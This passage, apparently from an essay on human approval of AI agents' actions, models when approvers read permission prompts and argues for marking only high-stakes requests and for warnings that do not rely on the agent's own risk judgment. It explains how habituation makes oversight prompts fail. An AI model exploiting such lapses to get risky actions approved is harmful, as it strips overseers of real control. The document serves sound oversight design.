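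A large enough $L$ can outweigh a high $c$ or a low $p$. This is the best reason to think that high stakes keep people scrutinizing requests despite repetition, and it fits Baumeister's report that incentives revive tired people. High stakes are less likely to overcome habituation, because an approver who clicks by reflex never weighs $L$ against $c$ or $p$.

An approver also cannot use the stakes to decide whether to read a request unless the stakes are visible beforehand. Suppose that 990 of 1,000 requests could each cause a loss of $100 and the other ten could each cause a loss of $100,000. The chance that a request is bad is 0.001 for both kinds, $d$ is still 0.5, and $c$ is still a dollar. If all the prompts look alike, the approver can judge only by the average possible loss, which is $1,099. That is below the $2,000 cut-off, so a rational approver reads none of the requests, including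 the ten that could each cause a $100,000 loss.

| Policy | Cost of reading | Average loss prevented | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read nothing | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Read everything | $1,000 | $550 | −$450 |
| Read only the ten high-stakes requests | $10 | $500 | $490 |

Marking the ten requests makes the best policy possible. It also reduces habituation, because only one prompt in 100 is marked. If a cautious designer marked 300 of the 1,000 requests, approvers would soon become as used to the mark as to the prompt itself.

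In the exam and razor experiments, people knew what they had at stake before they reached the arguments, so they could decide how much attention to give them. An approver who sees a permission prompt that looks like the previous 50 doesn't know the stakes in advance. If the size of the possible loss appears only in the fourth line of the command, the approver has to read that far before deciding whether the command needs close attention.

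Willison suggests avoiding the problem by running agents without access to data or tools that could do serious harm. This lowers $L$, so approving a request without reading it matters less. It is not always possible, because some useful work, such as paying claims or managing backups, requires such access.

When people must approve such actions, the warning should not depend on the AI system's own assessment of the risk. The system's request to delete the March backup is based on the assumption that the April copy works. If that were true, the company would lose nothing, so the system might label the request low-stakes in good faith. A useful prompt would state what the company would lose if the April copy turned out to be damaged.
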